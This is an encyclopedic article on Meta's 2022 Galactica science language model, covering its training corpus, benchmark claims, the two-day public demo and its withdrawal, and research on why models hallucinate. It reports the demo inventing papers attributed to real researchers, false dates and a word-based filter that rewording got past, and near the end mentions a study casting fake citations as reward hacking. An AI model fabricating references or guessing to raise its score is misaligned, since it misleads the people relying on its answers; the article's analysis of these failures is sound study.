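# Galactica: Meta's 2022 language model for science and the withdrawal of its public demo

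## What Galactica was and what its paper claimed

Galactica was a large language model for scientific work. Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company, released it on 15 November 2022 with a paper, a public demo and the model for anyone to download. Meta took the demo down two days later, after scientists had shown it producing fluent, confident articles that were false, some with references to papers that do not exist. People still disagree about why the model produced false content and whether the mistake was the release or the reaction to it.

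A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of text. It writes by predicting repeatedly, adding each result to the text so far. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, compares this to a fill-the-blank guessing game. The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or single characters. The text a model learns from is its corpus. What it learns is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A base model has only learned to continue text and has had no further training in how to respond to users. Galactica was a base model, so given the opening of an encyclopedia article on any subject, it would continue the article.

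### The team and its aim

The Galactica team came from Papers with Code, a website that Ross Taylor and Robert Stojnic started in 2018 to help machine learning researchers find the code for published papers. It later added leaderboards of the best-scoring systems on each test. The site joined Facebook's AI division in December 2019, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*. In Nathan Lambert's August 2024 podcast *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor said the Galactica team had seven or eight people and described them as product people who had ended up doing research.

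In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) start from the problem that scientists have too much to read. They note that the preprint server arXiv alone received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022. Search engines can find papers but don't organize the knowledge in them. That work falls to the people who write reviews and encyclopedia articles or annotate protein databases, and there are never enough of them. The team proposed a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge" and so do some of this work. It would write literature reviews and lecture notes on request, and might also find connections between papers that nobody had read together.

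Taylor and colleagues wanted to do much more than improve search. They wrote of "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks", a phrase that Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) later contrasted with the model's "abysmal outputs" in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*. Taylor told Lambert that the team also had a nearer-term agreement with Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use to write papers, to build Galactica in as a writing assistant. Authors would prompt it for citations they needed. The team used the model to suggest missing citations for its own paper and to help write the abstract and conclusion.

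### A small corpus, read four times

Most developers of large language models at the time trained them on whatever text they could collect from the web. The Galactica team wanted to find out whether a smaller, hand-picked corpus would work as well or better. Their corpus had 106 billion tokens, while those for GPT-3 (OpenAI's main model at the time) and PaLM (Google's) each had at least 300 billion. Scientific papers made up 83% of the Galactica corpus, code about 7%, and reference works such as Wikipedia and open textbooks another 6.5%. The rest was mostly databases of compounds and proteins, plus a small amount of heavily filtered web text.

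The paper reports that Galactica's training data included 48 million scientific papers. According to the breakdown in the appendix, about 40 million of these were abstracts only, because the team restricted itself to open-access text. The other 8 million or so were full papers, which account for most of the tokens. The team also filtered one of its largest sources of full text, dropping psychology, economics, history, philosophy and several other fields over concerns about quality, as well as journals whose papers drew few citations. What the introduction calls "humanity's scientific knowledge" was therefore mainly natural science, medicine and computing, with only the abstracts of most papers.

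Because the corpus was small, the team trained on it repeatedly, for 450 billion tokens in total, or about 4.25 passes. This went against the advice of the time, because earlier research had suggested that repeated text harms a model. Taylor and colleagues found that models of every size kept getting better at predicting text held back from training through four passes. Only the largest model began to get worse at the start of the fifth, and they stopped there. In the AI Engineer talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Taylor called this the first real empirical result behind the later rule of thumb that a model can benefit from about four passes over its data.

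The team trained five models, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. It limited the largest to a size that a single server node could run, which mattered because the team planned to give the model away. The team released the weights under a license that bars commercial use, according to the model card (a fact sheet for users) on Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page.

Alongside the papers and textbooks, the team included about 1.3 million task prompts in the training data, which matters a great deal for interpreting the results. The prompts paired questions with answers, passages with summaries, and molecules with properties, and made up only 0.3% of the corpus. Models are usually trained on such examples afterwards. Taylor and colleagues included them from the start so that Galactica would work on common tasks straight away and at smaller sizes. They thought later training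 would probably still improve it.

### Special tokens

The team gave several kinds of non-prose content common in scientific text their own markers. One pair of markers enclosed chemical formulas, written in a notation that represents a molecule as a string of letters and symbols. Another pair enclosed protein sequences, with one token for each amino acid. Because these strings appeared in documents that also described them in words, the model could learn to translate between the strings and the descriptions.

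Citations had a pair of their own. Wherever a paper in the corpus cited another, the team replaced the bracketed number or name with the title of the cited work and its first author's surname, between the citation tokens [START_REF] and [END_REF]. In a well-known 2017 paper on neural networks, the mention of an older technique then looks like this:

> "long short-term memory [START_REF] Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter [END_REF]"

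After training on millions of such sentences, the model predicts references the same way it predicts other text. When a user types a passage and ends it with the opening marker, the model writes a likely title and surname without looking anything up.

The working memory token, the word "work" in angle brackets, marked step-by-step working. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, which is too little to solve a problem of several steps all at once. By late 2022 researchers were already addressing this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out its steps before it answers, often by showing it a few worked examples. Taylor and colleagues saw a weakness in relying on prompting alone, because people who write out solutions skip the steps they do in their heads, which leaves gaps in the text a model learns from. They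 therefore built a set of about 21,500 worked problems, restored as many of the missing steps as possible, and enclosed the working in the new token.

The paper illustrates the working memory with a physics problem. A needle 35 mm long rests on water, and the task is to find how much force, beyond the needle's own weight, it takes to lift it off. The working memory begins with the surface tension of water, 0.0728 newtons per meter, and the rule that tension is force divided by length. The calculation doubles the needle's length because the water pulls along both sides, giving 0.0728 × (2 × 0.035). The working memory then contains a short Python program for the multiplication and the program's output, 0.0051. The final answer, 0.0051 newtons, follows after the working memory closes. The team did not run any programs in its experiments, so the model had to predict the output.

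Taylor said in the 2026 talk that this was an early form of the thinking tokens that reasoning models came to depend on. Galactica and the later models both do their working in a marked-off space before the answer. But the later models learned what to put there largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for right answers. Galactica, as Taylor told Lambert, learned it by imitating examples. There were few examples, and more than two fifths of them came from 50 templates with the numbers changed.

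### The headline results

The abstract leads with the scores in the table below. Chinchilla is a general-purpose DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and the version of PaLM shown has 540 billion.

| Test | Galactica | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out named equations in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| Mathematics sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 41.3% | Chinchilla: 35.7% |
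| MATH, a set of competition problems | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8% |
| PubMedQA, questions about biomedical research | 77.6% | Previous best: 72.2% |
| MedMCQA, medical exam questions | 52.9% | Previous best: 41.0% |

These were good results for a model of its size in 2022. Most of them also mean something narrower than the abstract suggests.

The team prompted each model with the names of 434 equations and graded the output by hand. Galactica had a large lead overall and was ahead in every field tested. However, Taylor and colleagues say they used this and similar probes during development to find gaps in the corpus and decide how to fill them. GPT-3's makers did not prepare for this test in that way, so preparation may explain part of Galactica's lead. Galactica had little or no advantage on some of the other probes. It scored 8.0% on a set of biomedical facts, slightly below GPT-3's 8.4%, and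 21% on questions about the 20 common amino acids, which are taught in first-year biochemistry.

On the MMLU mathematics questions, the working memory token accounts for nearly all of Galactica's lead over Chinchilla. Without it Galactica scored 35.8%, a tenth of a point above Chinchilla, which had answered directly. The paper also compares the two models on 19 science and mathematics subjects without working memory. Chinchilla scored higher on 12 of them, including all six in physics, chemistry and biology, though it was given five example questions per subject and Galactica none. Taylor and colleagues suggest that Galactica was weaker on high-school science because its corpus was mostly research papers. That seems plausible, but Chinchilla also scored higher on the college-level tests in physics, chemistry and biology.

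On MATH, the harder test, Galactica scored 20.4% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, using five worked examples, and 16.6% with the working memory token. The paper's introduction gives the 20.4% directly after a sentence about "our reasoning token approach", so a reader would naturally but wrongly credit the token. Both scores beat PaLM's by a wide margin, and the token has some advantage in needing no examples in the prompt.

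A stronger comparison than PaLM was Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), by Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues, had reported five months before Galactica's paper that Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH, or 50.3% when it attempted each problem many times and the most common answer counted. A version with 62 billion parameters, about half Galactica's size, scored 27.6%. Taylor and colleagues include Minerva's 33.6% in their results, but they categorize it separately, as a model specialized for mathematics, and leave it out of the abstract. The distinction is defensible, but awkward because Galactica was itself promoted as a model specialized for science.

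Galactica's corpus included prompts from the training sets of both medical tests. This was fair because the questions used for scoring were separate, the paper marks the results as "in-domain", and the previous record holders had also trained on the same kind of data. But the scores are weak evidence of how Galactica would handle an unfamiliar kind of question. The paper also reports that BLOOM, an open general-purpose model, scored 73.6% on PubMedQA with no examples, already above the previous record of 72.2%. Galactica, with a specialist corpus and practice on the test's format, scored four points higher than BLOOM.

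The largest gap in the evidence is that the paper does not separate the effect of curated scientific text from the effect of including prompts in the training corpus. Its central argument is that careful selection of text beats sheer quantity. The best support comes from 57 tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of mostly non-scientific language tests, on which Galactica averaged 48.7% against 43.4% for OPT, Meta's own 175-billion-parameter general model. The team kept the BIG-bench style of prompt out of the corpus, but included more than 250,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources. OPT and BLOOM score close to chance on many of the paper's multiple-choice exams, and Taylor and colleagues themselves argue that smaller models may hold the relevant knowledge but lack practice with the form of the task. If so, some of Galactica's lead over those two models came from the prompts rather than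 the curated science. The team did not run the obvious check, which was to train a model on the same corpus without the prompts, and they list the failure to separate the two effects among the paper's limitations.

Galactica's MMLU scores do not appear to be inflated by test questions in its training corpus. When the team removed every question that shared a run of 13 words with the corpus and scored the rest again, the results barely changed.

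The work on molecules and proteins attracted less notice. Without specific training for the task, the largest model gave the correct systematic name for 39.2% of compounds from their formulas alone. It also reproduced word for word the database description of a protein from the rock hyrax, a small African mammal. The corpus contained a closely related protein from the pygmy hippopotamus, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that the model was matching sequences to similar ones in the corpus. Making the model larger hardly improved its results on proteins with no close relative there.

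These scores are now of historical interest. In 2024, Taylor described MATH as almost solved, and *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) puts language models near expert level on structured mathematics exams.

### How the paper dealt with hallucination

Hallucination is output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. It is the obvious danger for a model meant to replace search, but the paper discusses it only briefly.

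Taylor and colleagues acknowledge problems with reliability at several points in the paper. In their review of earlier work, they grant that storing information in weights is less reliable than storing documents, because a model may blend separate facts together, but they add that the same looseness lets it make associations. When designing the citation token, the team tried identifying each cited work by a code instead of its title. Titles gave more correct citations but made smaller models more likely to cite works that don't exist, and the team chose titles knowing this. They describe Galactica's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as low in absolute terms. Under future work, they write that language models need some layer of verification, and that building one is "critical for production applications".

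The paper lists six limitations, and hallucination is not among them. The six are: the restriction to open-access text, the failure to separate the effects of the corpus from those of the prompts, a bias toward citing popular papers, the lack of a comparison with later training on instructions, weak general knowledge, and the fact that text cannot capture everything (the model had no representation of a molecule's shape, for instance). The paper also does not mention an error in one of its printed samples, a literature survey in which Galactica dates Rich Caruana's work on multi-task learning to 2017, twenty years after the 1997 paper that made it known.

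The team was aware of the problem. The model card on Hugging Face, which is much blunter than the paper, describes Galactica as "often prone to hallucination". It adds that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this and that the problem is worst for less-cited scientific concepts. It also warns developers against putting the model into production without safeguards.

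## The demo, the criticism and the withdrawal

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Visitors to the website typed a request into a text box and got back a literature review, an encyclopedia article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. Few of them had probably read the model card. According to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), the site billed Galactica as a new way to find and work with human knowledge of the universe.

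Papers with Code announced on Twitter that Galactica could summarize literature, solve math problems, generate wiki articles and write scientific code. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, went further on launch day, tweeting that a user could type a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) later criticized him for that claim. In a more modest tweet, quoted by the French AI magazine ActuIA, he compared the tool to driver assistance and said it would not write papers automatically but would make writing them less of a strain. The two tweets are hard to reconcile, and critics mostly quoted the first.

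The site carried warnings. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* noted fine print with every output saying that it might be unreliable and that language models tend to hallucinate. Another page told users in capital letters never to follow a language model's advice without checking it. The site's limitations section, quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled*, said that even a large model with high-quality data does not guarantee truth, and that its text can look authentic and confident while being wrong, as users then found.

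### Two days or three

The first complaints came within hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a longtime critic of this kind of AI, published *A Few Words About Bullshit* on the evening of the launch. He thought David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI from MIT, was perhaps the first to show the problem, with an encyclopedia article about bears in space. On 16 November another Twitter user, Dan Elton, mocked Meta for responding to researchers having too many papers to read by building a machine that produced limitless plausible text that might contain serious mistakes. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reproduced his post.

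On Thursday 17 November, Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, posted the most widely quoted thread about Galactica. Meta took the demo down the same day, early in the morning according to Vice. The Decoder's first article, also published that day, already reported the takedown.

The demo therefore ran for about 48 hours, from a Tuesday to a Thursday. Gizmodo reported that it lasted two days and MIT Technology Review three, and both are right. Many later accounts repeat the three-day figure, possibly because it was in MIT Technology Review's headline.

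Meta withdrew only the demo, so only casual use ended. The weights of all five models stayed online, and the statement announcing the pause directed researchers to them. Anyone with suitable hardware and some programming skill could still generate the same kinds of text, without the demo's filter or disclaimers.

### What users found

Some of the outputs that circulated came from people who had asked for nonsense, but the more telling ones came from experts who used the demo as Meta had suggested and asked about subjects they knew.

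Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, ran two queries on launch day and published the results as *Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022). Unusually, he listed what was right as well as what was wrong. He asked for a wiki article on the experiment to determine the gravitational constant, the number that sets the strength of gravity. He instead got an article about Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested general relativity. It correctly named Leonard Schiff as the physicist who proposed the mission, but described him as a graduate student in 1960 who received his doctorate in 1962. Schiff had earned his doctorate at MIT in 1937. According to the article, budget cuts ended an earlier mission, Gravity Probe A, in 1966, but NASA launched that mission in 1976.

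Davis also requested an article on the transit of Venus. It correctly defined a transit as Venus passing directly between the Earth and the Sun, but then listed dozens of them, including eight in the 1550s alone. Transits come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs. The article also gave 1882 as the last known transit, next to a caption for a picture of the 2004 one. Even a reader who isn't an astronomer could distrust that list of dates. The wrong date for Schiff's doctorate is more worrying because it looks ordinary, and a reader could catch it only by looking it up.

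Black asked about his own specialty, estimating realistic 3D models of clothed people from a single image or video. AI Business reported that Galactica produced a paper and a GitHub repository (a public store of program code) by Albert Pumarola, who worked at Meta's own Reality Labs. On another attempt, it produced the abstract of a paper by Thiemo Alldieck, who worked at Google. The papers and the code did not exist. The real names make these fabricated citations harder to spot, since a specialist who half remembers Pumarola's work would see nothing odd.

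Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess, writing in The Conversation, described a similar experience, though Galactica did not invent papers for them. When they asked it to explain concepts from their fields, it used all the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Marcus asked it for an encyclopedia article about himself and judged 85% of the result false, though plausibly phrased. Jill Walker Rettberg, who studies digital culture, wrote on her blog jilltxt that Galactica answered her questions with falsehoods and clichés and gave no references. She put this down to the lack of humanities research in the training corpus, and noted that Galactica tried to answer anyway.

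Other failures were much easier to see. When one user asked whether vaccines cause autism, which they do not, Galactica's answer went from no to yes and back to no within a few sentences. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, gave Galactica the start of a sentence about the number of spacecraft flybys of Pluto. Galactica wrote that the New Horizons probe had made 17, but the probe has made only one.

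The best-known example came from Tristan Greene, a reporter for The Next Web, who got Galactica to write research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) examined what he posted in *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article for Wikipedia's community newspaper. One paper recommended crushed glass as a source of dietary silicon, for healthy bones and connective tissue. A generated review described studies in which pigs fed crushed glass gained more weight and died less often. Dietary silicon is a real topic of research, and Greene thought this made the text dangerous because someone could mix it with genuine findings.

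Greene had asked for papers on a false premise, and a base model continues whatever text it gets. JPxG and colleagues remarked that if eating glass were good for people, papers about it would probably look like this. The example is therefore weak evidence about how Galactica treated honest users, but much better evidence that a dishonest user could have produced such text with little effort.

Greene and others also obtained racist and antisemitic articles in the same scholarly tone. The demo had a content filter meant to prevent such output, but the filter also drew criticism. Queries for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" all returned nothing, according to Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, although there is an enormous scientific literature on AIDS. MIT Technology Review reported that users saw a message saying the query had not passed the content filters and reminding them that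 this was a scientific language model.

Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face, posting as osanseviero (2022), assumed that Meta meant well but argued that the filter further marginalized minorities and defeated the purpose of a model for storing scientific knowledge. Taylor told Lambert in 2024 that the team would have offended people either way, because a demo without a block list produces offensive text and one with a block list excludes words that are harmless in context. The dilemma is real, but this filter had both problems, apparently because it screened the words of the request. It turned away a doctor asking about AIDS, while someone who wanted a bigoted essay could get one by rewording the request.

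Nobody measured how often Galactica was wrong in the demo. People posted the outputs that struck them and left many others unsaved, including the article JPxG and colleagues had requested about their own newspaper. Some of the model's statements were correct, as Davis's lists show, so Greene's statement that everything it produced was demonstrably wrong is too strong. But experts who checked its output in their own fields reported similar problems. Even Miles Cranmer, a Princeton astrophysicist who was excited about the project, advised people never to trust the output or keep it verbatim.

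### The critics' case

Black argued that Galactica's errors would be hard to detect because its text had the grammar and authority of science writing without any scientific method behind it. He predicted that the text would slip into real submissions, that Pumarola and Alldieck would then collect citations for papers they had not written, and that other authors would copy those citations into their own papers. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes". He did not think a warning about hallucination was enough, because nobody could take the text back once it was in circulation.

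For faulty generated text to be published, an author has to paste it in without checking it, and the reviewers have to miss it. LeCun thought people would be more careful than that, and replied to Greene that the literal job of academics and journalists is to seek the truth and avoid being fooled. Snoswell and Burgess were less confident, because peer reviewers are already short of time and a tool like this would let bad actors mass-produce fake papers.

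Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, objected to how Galactica was presented. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica: What Dangerous AI Looks Like* (2022) quoted him as saying that the model "pretends to be a portal to knowledge" but was really a "random bullshit generator". He told CNET, in a remark Gizmodo repeated, that it was a fancy version of the game in which a player types half a sentence and lets autocomplete finish the story. A more candid website would have partly answered his objection but done little to answer Black's, because the text would have been just as convincing when copied elsewhere.

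Emily Bender, a linguist at the same university, thought the problem was the technology itself. She wrote that a language model has information only about how word forms are distributed in its training data, so she found Galactica's fluent falsehoods "entirely predictable". She and her colleague Chirag Shah had published a paper in March 2022 arguing against using language models as search engines.

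Snoswell and Burgess asked who would benefit from Galactica. If a reader has to be an expert to check one of its explanations, it is useless as an explanation. At best, they wrote, the tool could be a fancy autocomplete for people fully competent in the subject. I find this the hardest objection to answer, at least for the summaries and lecture notes that Meta advertised, because it doesn't depend on bad actors or careless reviewers.

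While other critics worried about how often Galactica was wrong, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that someone might use a more powerful successor's output on chemistry and virology to make chemical weapons or bombs. Greene had obtained instructions for making napalm from Galactica, but they were incorrect. Hendrycks wanted Meta to add filters against such uses, and he suggested that researchers probe their models for these hazards before releasing them. He also noted that Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

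### How Meta and LeCun replied

Papers with Code said on Twitter that it had "paused the demo for now", but the demo never came back. It thanked people for trying the demo, said it appreciated the feedback, and added that the models remained available to researchers. Meta referred reporters who asked for an explanation to this statement, which gave no reason for the pause.

A Meta spokesman, Jon Carvill, said Galactica was a research experiment, "not a source of truth", and short-term work "with no product plans". The claim about product plans is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which Taylor later described, to build Galactica into Overleaf. Carvill may have meant only that Meta had no plans for a product of its own.

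LeCun was angrier, and once the demo was offline he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He told Davis that Galactica was not meant for the quick trials people were sharing. Davis rightly answered that in that case the home page should not invite visitors to submit a title for a wiki article.

LeCun also endorsed a tweet that blamed Marcus and people like him for getting the demo removed by abusing and misrepresenting the model. The statistician Andrew Gelman responded in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022) that Meta had made the decision to remove the demo and that Marcus did not work there. Gelman thought the company's official statement was much more reasonable than its chief scientist's, and said he would prefer to see the demo back up.

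### Why the demo came down

People at Meta have since given different accounts of the withdrawal. LeCun, who gave the first, said that the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter" that it took the demo down. In February 2023, someone asked him why researchers had to fill out a form to get Llama, Meta's next language model. He replied that the last time Meta made a model available to everyone, people had responded with vitriol and said the model would destroy the fabric of society.

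Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, gave a calmer account to VentureBeat (2023) a year after the launch. Meta pulled the demo, she said, "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She described Galactica as a research project with a "low-key release" and said the public came to expect a product that could write their papers. She conceded that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations. But LeCun had encouraged them on launch day by tweeting that Galactica would generate a paper.

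Both accounts can be true. A distressed team may have wanted the demo taken down while managers worried about misled users. But the accounts place the blame differently, and each suited the person giving it. LeCun was quarreling publicly with the critics. Pineau spoke after Llama had already succeeded, and was explaining what Meta had learned.

Taylor's comments complicate both. In a November 2023 post that Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote that his team of eight had been overstretched, had "lost situational awareness" and had released a demo of a base model without checks. That explains the launch more than the withdrawal. In 2024 he told Lambert that the criticism, which he considered overblown, had reached a critical point. He then mentioned a separate story about the demo coming down, which he was not sure he could discuss, and said that people would be astonished if they knew "the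 true reasons".

Taylor led the research, so he was in a position to know. His remark suggests that the vitriol and the concern for users are not the whole explanation, but he gave no hint of what else was involved. It is also unclear who made the decision. LeCun implied that the team did, while Pineau spoke of Meta as a whole, and neither said whether an order came from above.

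## Why the model invented citations, and whether that can be cured

Critics such as Emily Bender blamed Galactica's falsehoods on the technology itself, while Taylor blamed its made-up references on the demo. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* makes the critics' argument about later models, calling the problem "inextricably linked to how LLMs operate". Taylor told Lambert that Galactica's way of citing "actually worked really well", and he blamed one setting for the demo's tendency to "hallucitate". In the published transcript, he also calls this more an implementation issue, but that phrase is in square brackets, so it is probably a clarification added in editing.

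The two sides were partly arguing about different errors. A model like Galactica can go wrong in at least four ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others:

- It cites a paper that does not exist (a fabricated citation).
- It cites a real paper that does not support the claim.
- It makes a false statement in ordinary prose, like the wrong dates that Ernest Davis found.
- It elaborates a false premise that the user supplied, as with the papers on the benefits of eating glass.

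### How Galactica wrote a reference

Suppose a user types "In this paper we use the ResNet method" and then opens a citation. ResNet is a well-known design for image recognition, and the right reference is "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", by He. Galactica computes a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, perhaps "Deep". The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats through the title, the surname and the closing citation token, without any check against a list of papers.

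A famous paper's title appears so often in the corpus that each word strongly predicts the next. The model learns a title that appears only once much less well, and several continuations may be about equally likely. Once the model writes a wrong word, it continues from that word, so the rest of the title will fit the error. It is then likely to add the surname of someone who often writes on the subject. Something like this probably explains why Michael Black got nonexistent papers attributed to real specialists in his field.

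To decide whether to label cited works by title or by code, Taylor and colleagues trained two 6.7-billion-parameter models, one with each kind of label, and prompted both for the papers behind 1,705 machine learning methods. The table gives some of the results from the paper's appendix, grouped by how often the corpus cites the correct paper.

| Citations in corpus | Titles: correct | Titles: nonexistent | Titles: wrong paper | Codes: correct | Codes: nonexistent | Codes: wrong paper |
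|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 5–9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| 25–49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 37.9% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

Identifying papers by code instead of title nearly eliminated fabricated citations, but mostly replaced them with real papers that were wrong. Codes also produced fewer correct citations than titles did, except for the most-cited works. A wrong code is arguably worse for the reader than an invented title, because a search will show that the title doesn't exist, while a reader has to open a real paper to find out that it's irrelevant. Using titles was therefore defensible, provided that a person or a program searched for them.

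Results were worse on a second test, which used the names of 4,735 datasets. When the corpus cited the right paper only once, the model trained on titles was correct 1.4% of the time and named a nonexistent paper 62.5% of the time.

### How often the largest model was right

The main citation tests used all five Galactica models. In one, the models had to name the paper that introduced each of 644 machine learning concepts, and the 120-billion-parameter model got 51.9% right. On 110 concepts from other fields, such as the Breit-Wigner distribution in physics, it scored 69.1%. The third test was closest to the planned writing assistant for Overleaf. The team cut off 1,869 passages from real papers just before a citation, and Galactica supplied the original reference 36.6% of the time.

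Taylor and colleagues compared this with search systems that look for the best match in an index of papers. On the third test, a keyword search scored 5.3%, and a neural search system the team had trained on 10 million examples scored 8.2%. They took the result as a sign that language models could replace systems that store and retrieve documents.

The comparison leaves out that a search system can only return papers in its index, so even its misses are real papers. When Galactica missed, it may have named another paper that suited the passage, an irrelevant one or one that didn't exist. Taylor told Lambert that when the model couldn't identify a paper to cite, it sometimes cited a general review of the subject. The largest model's scores count all these misses alike, so they don't show how often it invented papers. The figures that separate them come from the 6.7-billion-parameter models,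 and the largest model probably did better.

### The demo's temperature

Taylor's explanation for the demo is its temperature setting, which controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable next token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Taylor said the team raised the temperature to 0.7 because the text read better. The transcript adds, again in brackets, that this made the citations less accurate.

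If the model gives token *i* a probability of p_i, then at temperature T the software picks that token with probability

p_i^(1/T) ÷ Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens it could pick. Take an invented case with three options, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7 these become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. If writing a title involves five such choices, all five follow the most probable path only about 16% of the time (0.69 multiplied by itself five times). At a temperature of zero they always do. But if the leading option has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the five choices stay on the path about 99% of the time, even at 0.7.

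The demo's temperature setting would therefore have done little harm to references the model had learned well. It mattered most when the most probable tokens led to the right title by only a narrow margin. For the most obscure papers, the most probable tokens may have led to an invented title, and a temperature of zero would have produced the same false title every time. The high fabrication rates in the appendix came from the team's own tests, not the demo. Taylor gave no figures for the demo at a lower temperature, so it is unknown how much of the problem the setting caused, though anyone who can run the public weights could find out.

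Citation tokens mark where a reference begins and ends, so the software could have used a temperature of zero there and kept 0.7 for the prose. It could also have searched for each title and withheld any it did not find. Taylor told Lambert that the team built on existing databases such as CrossRef and filled many gaps, so the team already had much of the index needed for this search. Taylor is therefore largely right that the implementation was at fault for invented references between citation tokens.

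His account doesn't cover the other errors. Davis's wrong dates appeared in ordinary prose, and lowering the temperature cannot supply a date that the model never learned. It also would not have done much about the glass papers, because their false premise came from the user.

### Whether cleaner data helped

A corpus of scientific papers should contain fewer falsehoods than the open web, so training on it might make a model more truthful. The Galactica paper's best evidence on this is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest Galactica model chose the right answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM. Since Galactica did poorly even with a curated corpus, Taylor and colleagues inferred that bad data is not the only reason language models struggle with this test. That seems right, and it suggests that curation alone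 is not enough. But the test is multiple choice and mostly concerns popular misconceptions, so it doesn't measure how often a model makes up a paper.

A year after the launch, Joelle Pineau said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was fine-tuned on scientific literature, according to VentureBeat. The article gives no figures, and "fine-tuned" is slightly inaccurate, since the team trained Galactica on scientific text from the start rather than adapting an existing model. Pineau may be right, but the published evidence doesn't show it. Galactica's five-point lead over OPT on TruthfulQA is weak support, and the paper's citation tests compare it only with search systems. A fair test would give Galactica and other language models the same requests for references.

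### Why prediction leads to guessing

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that clean data could be enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model should still produce some errors even if its training text contained none. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

The proof connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Any language model can be used to test whether a statement is true, by counting it as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues showed that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus two corrections. The first correction is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things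 occur in the text. Ordinary training pushes a base model toward good calibration.

The test is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. For such facts, the share that appears exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

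The title of an obscure paper is a little like a birthday, because much of the wording is arbitrary even if you know the subject. Galactica's citation results don't test the theorem, since the corpus cited every paper in the table at least once. But they show a similar pattern, in that Galactica fabricated citations more often for papers that the corpus cited less.

Galactica was a base model, so this part of the argument supports the critics. But Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They think later models keep guessing largely because of how developers score them. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by always guessing than by sometimes giving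 that answer.

They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This scoring should reduce both fabricated citations and false prose. It would do less to prevent the model from citing real papers that don't support its claims, unless the scorer also read the papers.

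### What further training changed

Developers now train most base models further before releasing them, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which such training reduced falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but it may have made false references more common.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. When asked for citations, the models with further training fabricated much more, while three of the four base models fabricated less.

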